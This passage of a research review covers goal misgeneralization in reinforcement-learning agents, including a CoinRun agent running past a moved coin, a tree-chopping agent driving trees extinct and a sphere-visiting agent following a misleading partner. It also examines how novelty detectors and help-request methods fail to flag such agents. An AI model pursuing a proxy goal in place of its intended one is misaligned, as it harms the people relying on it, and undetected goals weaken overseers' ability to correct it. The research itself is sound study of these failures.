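A detector of unknown classes would have found nothing unusual, because the only change was that the monsters were gone. The agent had also created this new situation by doing its task well. Its training did contain relevant evidence, since the agent earned reward for apples and never for shields. But a preference for shields reduced reward so little in 25 steps that training put little pressure on the agent to lose it.

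In another grid, the agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It learned continuously, with no separate test phase. Early on, chopping faster was always better, so the agent's experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As its skill improved, the agent cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and never recovered. The experience that could distinguish the two goals came only after the agent had chopped too many trees.

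### Two proxies from one reward

When a reward is consistent with more than one goal, parts of the same system can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues found this in CoinRun when they compared the policy with the critic in levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate of future reward peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the agent kept running. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

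Underspecification explains the two proxies, because both fit levels that end at a wall with a coin beside it. The policy then continued a familiar action beyond the end of any level it had played, which the closed-world explanation accounts for.

The mismatch could serve as an alarm, although Langosco and colleagues don't propose this. An agent could be designed to stop if the critic's estimate falls while the agent keeps moving. This might have stopped the agent beyond the wall, but it would not have helped with the original failure, because the critic's estimate depended on the coin no more than the policy's actions did.

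### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour instead of shape.

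Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this conclusion. The program shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it. In about half of the levels they sampled, this erased the red line completely, while the gem disappeared in only about 20%. In many trials, therefore, the agent could not have chosen the line because it was not in the image.

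They rebuilt the test with small mazes in which both objects were always visible, and trained over 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and its training levels.

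The explanation is that computers store an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line in either the red channel or the green one, and the reward is the same either way. An agent that relies on the green channel can't distinguish a green line from the yellow one it saw in training, while an agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line on a black background. With black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

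So the agents hadn't really chosen between "yellow things" and "lines", and a researcher who considered only those two options would have misidentified the proxy. The change with the random seed is a clear sign of underspecification. But the agents' perception was also closed. An agent can't reject an object that doesn't register in the channel it uses, and it treats any object that resembles the target in that channel as the target.

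The channel explanation is incomplete, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge. They trained 100 agents on a red line, visible in only one channel against a black background, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between them, and the researchers could not explain why.

### A misleading partner and a needless question

Researchers designed most of these failures, but Shah and colleagues describe the sphere-visiting agent's tendency to follow a misleading partner as a failure found "in the wild". Another team had built the agent to learn from others. In training, the partner either showed the correct order or dropped out partway through an episode, but never misled the agent. The reward depended only on the spheres the agent visited, but the agent was also trained to predict the partner's position, which may have made following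 easier to learn.

Following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order required the same route throughout training, so the goal was underspecified. The agent also had no category for an unreliable partner, so it followed one as it had followed reliable partners, much as a closed-set classifier assigns a known label to an input from an unknown class.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues raises a difficulty for systems that ask for help. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a redundant question, such as asking for the value of 6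 when given 6 + 2 to evaluate.

The prompt clearly stated that the computer should give the answer once it knew all the values, but the examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question, then answer". This matters for open-set recognition because a reject option is supposed to produce outputs like questions. Gopher's question about the 6 was a familiar response carried over from the examples, and it didn't indicate that anything was unknown. Designers who train an agent to ask for help also need evidence about when it has learned to ask.

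### A preference ranking for every agent

The most systematic study of which goals agents learn is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by Brown and Young. They trained agents to reach an object in random 8-by-8 mazes. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Some agents learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, while others were then trained a second time with a different object as the goal. These two groups contained 108 agents. Another 190 were trained with distractors, which were objects that earned no reward, for a total of 298.

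For the tests, Brown and Young added the colour green and two shapes, the circle and the hollow diamond. No agent had trained with any of these as a goal, although some had encountered green distractors. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any, within 200 steps.

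Nothing in training required an agent to behave consistently when faced with two unfamiliar objects. To find out whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object a score *V* for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that the agent prefers object *A* to object *B* is then

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% probability of being preferred. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. They would not have predicted the agent's choices this well if it had chosen at random, or if it had preferred *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*.

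The rankings depended on features of the training goal. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes. An agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. In general, shape mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

The yellow gem seemed to show the opposite. Image size may explain the difference. Each square was 16 pixels wide in these mazes but only two or three in the largest mazes of the earlier experiment, too few to show much of a shape.

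The two explanations each explain part of these results. Agents applied a trained response to objects they had never seen, as the closed-world explanation predicts. But "reach crosses" and "reach red things" fit training on red crosses equally well, so the agents' pursuit of crosses can't be explained by the reward and depended instead on which features the network learned most readily.

### How early goals persist

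Agents trained in two stages kept some preferences from the first stage. One agent, trained to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses, came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern.

The second stage of training did not push this agent to drop its old goal, because the mazes contained no blue diamonds and so its preference for them never reduced its reward. A database under the closed-world assumption treats whatever its records omit as false. These agents did something closer to the reverse, keeping preferences that the later training did not cover.

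The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red even more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. It already headed for red things, so it could reach red crosses without learning to value crosses. Reversing the order of two stages like these could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

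Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, without looking at the agent. In place of the network's 4.8 million parameters, it simulates ten hidden variables, written **w**, as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of its features, with a 1 for each feature it has, such as "red" and "cross", and a 0 for the rest.
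2. Compute the object's value as $v=\phi\cdot S\mathbf{w}$. The matrix *S* sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
3. Convert values into choices. If a maze contains one object, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is $e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. With two objects, each gets a share in proportion to $e^{v}$, and reaching neither counts as an option with value zero.
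4. For each stage of training, adjust **w** in small steps towards a higher chance of reaching the goal. A term weighted by a constant τ keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable, so learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.
5. Begin the next stage with the **w** that the last one produced.

If no distractor is present, the result of a whole stage has a simple form:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{w}+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot S\mathbf{w}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\;S^{T}\phi$$

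The numerator is the amount by which the goal's value still falls short. The formula makes up the shortfall by changing only the current goal's features and any others that *S* links to them.

A simplified case shows how persistence arises. Suppose the agent learns all features equally fast, the features don't affect one another, all values start at zero, and 1/τ is 1.4. Training on red diamonds divides the 1.4 equally between "red" and "diamond". A red cross is then already worth 0.7 because it is red, so training on red crosses adds only another 0.7, divided equally between "red" and "cross".

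| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red crosses only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The agent still prefers diamonds because the second stage does not change that preference. Red gains value, and the cross ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had.

Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers to the data, comprising *S*, τ and a common starting value, and used them for all 298 agents. The method then correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties, or 79% when they considered only the relative rates at which agents reached the two objects. A version that ignored everything before the last stage scored 77.3% on the first measure, so the early stages matter. A version that used both stages but not their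 order scored 87.1%, almost as high as the full method, so the order effects, though real, account for little of the overall variation.

The method also worked on kinds of training not used to fit it. When Brown and Young fitted it only to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones, its error was 0.185, about half the 0.378 of a predictor that gives every outcome the same probability. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. In this setting, the goal that emerges from an underspecified reward is fairly predictable, but the concept of open-space risk does not predict which goal it will be.

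### Objects that agents leave alone

The episodes in which an agent reached neither object are the closest thing to a refusal in these experiments. A strictly closed-world agent should have few of them, since it would treat every new object as one it had learned to pursue.

Brown and Young ranked "no object" alongside the objects and set its score to zero. Objects scored below zero on average, so agents typically didn't pursue most of them. For example, if both objects in a maze scored −200, the agent would be expected to reach neither in about 61% of episodes. This counts against the strictest closed-world explanation, because the agents extended their response to objects that shared a salient feature with a training goal and largely left the others alone.

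The most interesting case would be a maze in which both objects are new in colour and in shape. Only the green circle and the green hollow diamond qualify, so just one of the 276 pairs is wholly novel, and Brown and Young don't report how often agents reached neither object in it. Their fitted parameters do allow an estimate. For an agent trained only on red crosses, the formula gives the green circle a value of about −1.92 and the green hollow diamond about −1.36. The predicted chance of reaching neither is then

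$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.92}+e^{-1.36}}\approx 0.71$$

By the same formula, this agent has an 81% chance of reaching a red cross on its own. The 71% comes from an imperfect model for one training history, and the rate in actual episodes could be quite different.

An agent that leaves an object alone has not necessarily recognised it as unknown. The agents had no action for stopping or asking, and training penalised them 0.1 for every step that did not reach the goal, so they had an incentive to keep moving. An agent that reached nothing in 200 steps may have been indifferent to both objects, or it may have been stuck.

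Agents trained on goals with more distinct features pursued more of the test objects, which suggests that varied training may not solve the whole problem. Although varying the coin's position taught agents which goal the designers meant, varying the goal object made agents less likely to leave unfamiliar objects alone.

### The limits of small mazes and games

Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples provide little evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. They suggest testing an agent by varying each feature that stayed fixed throughout its training and counting how many of these features change its goal.

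Brown and Young's high accuracy is also partly due to the environment they chose. Every object in it has one colour and one shape, and they model the object's value as the sum of a value for each. The goals of a system that books flights or writes software don't come with such a clear list of features, so somebody would have to find the right features before fitting a model. Brown and Young also used only one network design and one training algorithm, with at most two stages of training.

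They also trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that the many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. This is reasonable for estimating average effects, but it can't show how much a particular agent's goal depends on chance. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the seed, exactly one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. They could find it because simplifying the maze had cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They consider the same experiment infeasible for frontier AI models, so a rare goal of this kind could go unnoticed in those models.

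## Tests of novelty detectors on image classifiers

An agent that could detect situations unlike its training could stop before acting on the wrong goal. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on image classifiers, because they can train a classifier on some classes, show it pictures from others and count how often it flags them as new. The success rate depends heavily on how closely the new classes resemble the old ones.

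A novelty detector gives each image a familiarity score and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold. Researchers usually report two measures of its performance. The AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random novel one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The false acceptance rate is the share of novel images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Lower is better, and guessing would give 95%.

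### Scores from outputs and scores from features

One family of detectors uses only the classifier's outputs. If $z_k$ is the raw score (or logit) for class *k*, the most common choices are the maximum probability, the maximum logit and the energy score:

$$S_{\text{prob}}=\max_k\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad S_{\text{logit}}=\max_k z_k,\qquad S_{\text{energy}}=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the maximum probability and the maximum logit each discard information. The maximum probability ignores how large the raw scores are overall. Suppose one image scores 6 for dog, 2 for frog and 1 for bird, and another scores 2, −2 and −3. Both get a probability of 0.98 for dog, because the differences between the scores are the same. The maximum logit separates them, at 6 and 2, but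 ignores the scores of the other classes. The energy score uses every class and gives 6.02 and 2.02.

The other family uses the features that the network computes just before its outputs. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance. Write *e*(*x*) for the features of image *x*, $\mu_c$ for the average features of class *c*, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary, and vary together, among familiar images. The familiarity score is

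$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

A difference counts for more in a feature that varies little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a difference of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 16 in the second. OpenMax also measures distance from a class mean, but it uses the raw class scores instead of features.

### Easy tests and hard ones

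Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition: a Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?* that classifiers that were better at telling known classes apart were also better at rejecting unknown ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 on small benchmarks. For networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. The researchers beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks by training an ordinary classifier for longer and on more varied versions of its images, then using the maximum logit to detect unknown classes.

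The choice of unknown classes also affected performance far more than openness did, which supports the criticism that openness depends only on the number of classes, not on what they look like.

More recent tests show how much this choice matters. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a strong classifier, on each set of novel images and reported the best result for each set. This makes the detectors look better than they would in use, because nobody can choose a detector this way before seeing the novel images.

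| Novel images | False acceptance rate with the best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| The hard set from Vaze and colleagues | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues made the last set from 655 pictures in ImageNet's validation set whose original labels were wrong and whose true class isn't on ImageNet's list. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, that somebody had labelled an electric ray. These pictures are unusually hard because each had passed a human check as a known class. Results on the hard set from Vaze and colleagues may overstate the detectors' errors, because many older test sets include some pictures of known classes, which a detector is right to accept.

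Better classifiers still do modestly better on the new set. EVA02-L has an accuracy of 91.5% on the known classes, compared with 84.9% for the older ResNet-50, and a false acceptance rate of 65.0%, compared with 80.2%. New detectors also bring modest gains. The method proposed in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) had the lowest average error in the paper's comparison, but it still accepted 70% of the hard set from Vaze and colleagues, compared with 81% for the maximum probability.

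A detector that works on one network may fail on another. *DAVIS* (Hassan, 2026) reports tests of ASH-S, a method that edits a network's features before computing an energy score. ASH-S had an average false acceptance rate of 32% on one network and 99% on another. The maximum probability was mediocre on both, at 65% and 67%. A developer therefore can't assume that the winner of a published benchmark will work on a different network, let alone on an agent's policy.

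Images from unknown classes closely related to known ones are hard to reject because the classifier confidently assigns them to the known classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

### Do the scores measure novelty?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither feature-based nor output-based scores measure novelty. Feature-based scores measure whether an image's features are unusual, and output-based scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to choose. Both can differ from novelty, because a network can learn to tell known classes apart without learning what distinguishes them from everything else.

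Their clearest example is a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the detector, using the Mahalanobis distance, separated them from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, hardly better than guessing. The network can use fur or legs to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have those too. Nothing in training required it to represent what distinguishes dogs from cats, so the features it computed for dogs fell almost entirely among those for cats.

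Li and colleagues ran an oracle test to find out how often information is missing in this way. They paired each of four networks trained on ImageNet with each of three sets of novel images. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate familiar images from novel ones, then tested it on images it had not seen. This oracle has a large advantage over a real detector because it trains on examples of the novelty it has to find. It still made mistakes on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the shortfall in its AUROC irreducible error. The term is slightly too strong, since a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, but the shortfall is a reasonable estimate of how much the features leave out.

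Real detectors did worse than the oracle, so they also failed to use available information. To measure this, Li and colleagues computed the main directions in which the features of familiar and novel images varied, and kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 strongest, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a designer has to know what kind of novelty to expect to choose the right features.

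Output-based scores have a further problem, because a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so uncertainty about which class to choose is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with novel images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images, although these textures belong to none of ImageNet's classes as the test defines them.

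A detector that lets through only 1.2% of unfamiliar plants, as in the table above, is useful whatever it measures, so Li and colleagues' argument probably doesn't rule out the whole approach. An indirect measure can work well when novel inputs also have unusual features or produce uncertain labels. Their argument matters most when novel inputs look familiar to the network, which is probably the case for a moved coin.

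*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports their distinction between information that is present and information that a detector can use. Balachandran tested 19 combinations of network and novel class, using documents and text as well as images. A classifier trained with labelled examples of the novelty achieved an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The gap varied widely. For one class of office memos, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the classifier 0.985. For posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.882 for the classifier.

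Balachandran also found that a mistake in building a test can make a working detector look like it failed. In an earlier version of the test, the memos counted as novel even though they were in the training data. A detector scored 0.326, worse than guessing, because it correctly recognised the memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

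### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer proposed a more specific account of what the maximum logit measures. Their familiarity hypothesis is that detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features. They counted active features and also tested three predictions of the hypothesis.

The first prediction was that hiding the familiar object in a picture would make the picture look novel. When the researchers blurred the main object in pictures from known classes and compared these with ordinary pictures from novel classes, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. The second prediction was that learning more features would help. They trained one network on 10 classes and another on the same 10 plus 80 more, then measured how well each network's scores for the shared 10 classes revealed classes that neither network had seen. The AUROC was 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for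 the second.

Dietterich and Guyer's third prediction was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it concentrates on features that matter to each class. It did so easily in their experiments, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on one small benchmark. But in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, improved versions of the Mahalanobis distance were the best detectors for six of eight networks. These versions first scale every feature vector to the same length, which removes the overall drop in activity that Dietterich and Guyer found in novel images. The pattern of features must also carry useful information.

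Experiments in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) agree with the hypothesis. For example, with a classifier of handwritten digits, noisy images were easier to reject than clear characters from other alphabets, which share many strokes with digits. But a detector that only measured distance from the digits would probably show the same pattern, so this is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

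The hypothesis implies that a detector can miss a novel object when a familiar one is in the same image. If a photograph shows a dog beside a raccoon, the dog supplies all the familiar features and keeps the score high, so the detector overlooks the raccoon. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. This would help with the raccoon but not with a moved coin, because the coin is a familiar object.

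### Larger networks and examples of the unknown

If detectors fail because networks learn too few features, larger networks with more varied training should help. They do, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues tested networks up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large model trained on images from the internet. With this model, even the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a hard set of novel images, and the best real detector scored well below the oracle.

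Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier on a second collection of images and rewards it for assigning equal probability to every known class on those images. In Li and colleagues' tests on a small network, this improved the detection of most new classes. But it also made the network more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of the known classes, such as noisy pictures. Designers who want an agent to play well in unfamiliar levels would face the same trade-off.

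One can also add an "unseen" class to the classifier and train it with examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unseen". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "unseen" class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. In open-set recognition, the cups and skyscrapers would be called known unknowns, and the network generalised from them only to similar things.

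Another method is to measure the uncertainty in the network's parameters, often by training several networks and checking whether their outputs differ. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the familiar data grow. With unlimited pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the parameters would be settled, but a picture of a raccoon would still be novel. In their experiment, detection got worse as they added familiar data.

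Modelling the familiar data perfectly is also not enough. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and novel ones come from the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data rates numbers far from 0 in either direction as unusual, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that rates larger numbers as more novel reaches 0.92, the best possible here, but choosing it requires knowing that novel inputs tend to be larger. If they were centred on −2, the same detector would do far worse than guessing.

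### A closed list of labels

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) points out that vision-language models also make the closed-world assumption, because they classify a picture by choosing from a list of labels. Such a model converts both images and text into vectors in a shared space, then picks the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. If the list contains only "dog", "frog" and "bird", the model has to choose one of them for a raccoon, even though the huge number of captioned pictures it learned from surely included raccoons.

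One test showed six models 50,000 ImageNet pictures, each of them twice. The first time, the list of possible answers contained all 1,000 labels. The second time, the correct label was removed, so every answer was wrong. Answers were then accepted or rejected using a threshold on an uncertainty score. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of the correct answers from the first round, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were correct, even with the best score for each model. This figure would be higher in an application where unknown objects were rare, since half of the questions in this test had no right answer. When the threshold was set so that 95% of accepted answers were correct, the models kept at most about 11% of their correct answers.

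The obvious fix is a longer list. Miller and colleagues found that simply adding more and more labels made the models worse, both at classifying familiar objects and at rejecting unknown ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues had more success by choosing the extra labels carefully and using them only for rejection. If $a(x,t)$ measures how similar image *x* is to label *t*, the familiarity score is the share of similarity that falls on the known labels:

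$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c}a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c}a(x,t_c)+\sum_{m}a(x,\hat t_m)}$$

The $t_c$ are the known labels and the $\hat t_m$ are the extra ones. Suppose an image of a raccoon has a total similarity of 2 to the known labels. With no extra labels, its score is 1. If we add "raccoon" as an extra label, with a similarity of 6, the score drops to 0.25.

The choice of extra labels made an enormous difference. The table shows the false acceptance rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k, averaged over eight vision-language models.

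| Extra labels | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| None, best output-based score | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 near relatives of the known classes, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The true labels of the novel images | 13.8% |

When given the true labels, the models could recognise most of the novel images, so they already had the necessary information. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that detectors fail to use information in the features. It also means a model's wide knowledge doesn't help it reject an object unless a person or another model thinks of a suitable alternative to put on the list. The same would apply to a list of candidate goals that left out the intended one.

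### When the classifier relies on a proxy

In most of these tests, the classifier had learned its known classes properly. An agent with a proxy goal is more like a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong feature. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied this case in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They used the Waterbirds dataset, in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, each shown against a background of water or land. The background doesn't determine the right answer, but it can help to predict it, much as the end wall predicted the coin's location.

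Ming and colleagues varied the strength of this link. At a correlation of 0.5, half of the waterbirds appeared on water and half of the landbirds on land, so the background did not help identify the bird. At 0.9, the background matched the bird 90% of the time. They tested the detectors on scenes of land and water without birds, and on three sets of unrelated images. The table gives false acceptance rates for the energy score.

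| Correlation in training | Empty land and water scenes | Other scenes (iSUN) | Other scenes (LSUN) | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 43.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 57.4% | 52.7% | 43.9% |

Relying on the background made detection worse even for house numbers, which have nothing to do with water or land. The exact figures are uncertain because Ming and colleagues trained only four networks for each setting, and the results for empty scenes typically varied by 12 or 13 points. But the rates rose in every column, and the same trend appeared in other collections.

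The classifier had learned to use the background to choose a label, since it labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird". In a second task, Ming and colleagues trained a classifier to tell grey hair from other hair, using photographs in which most of the grey-haired people were men. It classified 86.5% of bald men as having grey hair.

Feature-based scores helped much more with unrelated images than with empty scenes. At a correlation of 0.7, switching from the maximum probability to the Mahalanobis distance cut the false acceptance rate from 47.5% to 0.8% for unrelated images, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% for empty scenes. The best of the five scores tested still accepted 58% of the empty scenes. On a simpler task with coloured digits, the same score accepted only 4%, so a proxy doesn't always cause a detector to fail.

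They also prove that such errors can come with any level of confidence. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and an image contains nothing that resembles either. If *s* is the strength of the watery background and the positive constant β sets how heavily the classifier relies on it, the probability it gives to "waterbird" is

$$P(\text{waterbird})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta s}}$$

With β at 1, a background strength of 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence, and a stronger background raises it further. A threshold on confidence therefore can't reliably catch these images. The proof uses a simplified model with bell-curve features. In that model, the problem can persist even after training in several environments, provided there are no more environments than background features and the environments' average backgrounds differ enough. Some combination of the background features then predicts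 the label equally well in every environment. As in CoinRun, varied training removes the proxy only if the variation makes the proxy unreliable.

An empty water scene corresponds to a CoinRun level with an end wall and no coin. A waterbird on land would correspond to the moved coin, and would be novel if training had shown waterbirds only on water. But even at a correlation of 0.9, a tenth of the waterbirds in training were on land, whereas the CoinRun agents never saw a coin away from the end of the level. Ming and colleagues didn't test whether detectors would flag a waterbird on land, because a classifier should label it correctly instead of rejecting it.

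## Tests of agents that detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help

Unlike the novelty detectors tested on image classifiers, which only had to sort photographs, an agent has to detect an unfamiliar situation while it is acting and ask for help early enough for the answer to change what it does next. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) most directly tested whether this can prevent goal misgeneralization in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They moved the coin in CoinRun and let the agent consult an expert.

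### A CoinRun agent with an expert to consult

Trinh and colleagues trained a "weak" agent in levels where the coin was always at the far right, and an "expert" agent in levels where the coin could be anywhere. They then put the weak agent into 1,000 levels where the coin could be anywhere. At each step, the weak agent either chose its own move or asked the expert to choose it.

An agent that always asks plays as well as the expert, so a fair comparison must account for how often each method asks. The researchers plotted average reward against the percentage of steps on which the agent asked. They didn't assign a penalty to questions because the right penalty varies so much between applications. One method is better than another if it gets a higher average reward at the same percentage.

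Five of their methods use the weak agent's own uncertainty about its next move. The policy gives each possible move a probability and then draws one at random. The agent asks if the highest probability is low, if the highest raw score is low, if the probability or raw score of the move it has drawn is low, or if the entropy of the probabilities is high. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread:

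$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

With four possible moves, the entropy is 1.39 nats if all are equally likely and 0.17 nats if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the scores in training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its highest probability fell below the 20th percentile of its training values. In the test levels, this made it ask on very nearly 20% of steps. It would have asked more often if the moved coins had made it much less sure of its actions. Its overall confidence therefore seems to have been about the same as in training, though it could have risen in some places and fallen in others.

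The other two methods use Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector. It trains a neural network *g* to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a chosen centre *c*, so that they fill a small ball. The anomaly score of a new input *x* is its distance from the centre:

$$s(x)=\lVert g(x)-c\rVert$$

Like the bounded classifiers of open-set recognition, Deep SVDD accepts only a limited region around the familiar data, but it learns the space in which it measures distance. If a level with a moved coin falls inside that region, the detector does not flag it as unfamiliar. One version of the detector received the raw screen image, and the other received the weak agent's latent representation of the screen, taken from the second-to-last layer of its policy.

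### Requests at the wall

With each of these methods, the weak agent earned more than it did without help, and with the action-based ones this was true even when it asked very rarely. The five action-based scores performed about equally well. But when Trinh and colleagues examined the runs, they found that the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely at the coin.

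Asking for help at the wall can still be useful in CoinRun, because the agent may be able to go back, but it would be useless in a task where passing the coin did permanent damage. Asking only then makes sense if these scores measure doubt about the next move. An agent whose proxy goal is to run right has no such doubt while the way is clear, and becomes unsure only when it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end.

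The detector that used the agent's latent representation did clearly better than the action-based scores, while the one that used raw images did only slightly better. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels for its position to stand out in a raw image.

Trinh and colleagues then compared all these methods with an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step. Asking at random significantly outperformed the action-based scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD. They suspect that it worked because it spread the questions over the whole level. For example, an agent that asks on 20% of steps has an 89% chance of asking at least once in any ten steps, so the expert will probably make some moves near the coin. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no help until it has passed the coin.

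The latent version of Deep SVDD also asked throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin's appearance. It may have done well because of when it happened to ask, without detecting the moved coin. Improving on an agent that never asks is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, and an agent that asks at random is a better baseline.

### Does the agent represent the coin?

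To find out how much better a help policy could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels to choose between the weak agent's move and the expert's. One policy received the raw screen image and the other received the weak agent's features. Like the oracle in the tests of image classifiers, these policies had an advantage that no real detector would have, but they showed what information was available. The table shows how often each policy asked for help.

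| Input to the help policy | Steps with the coin visible | Steps with no coin visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

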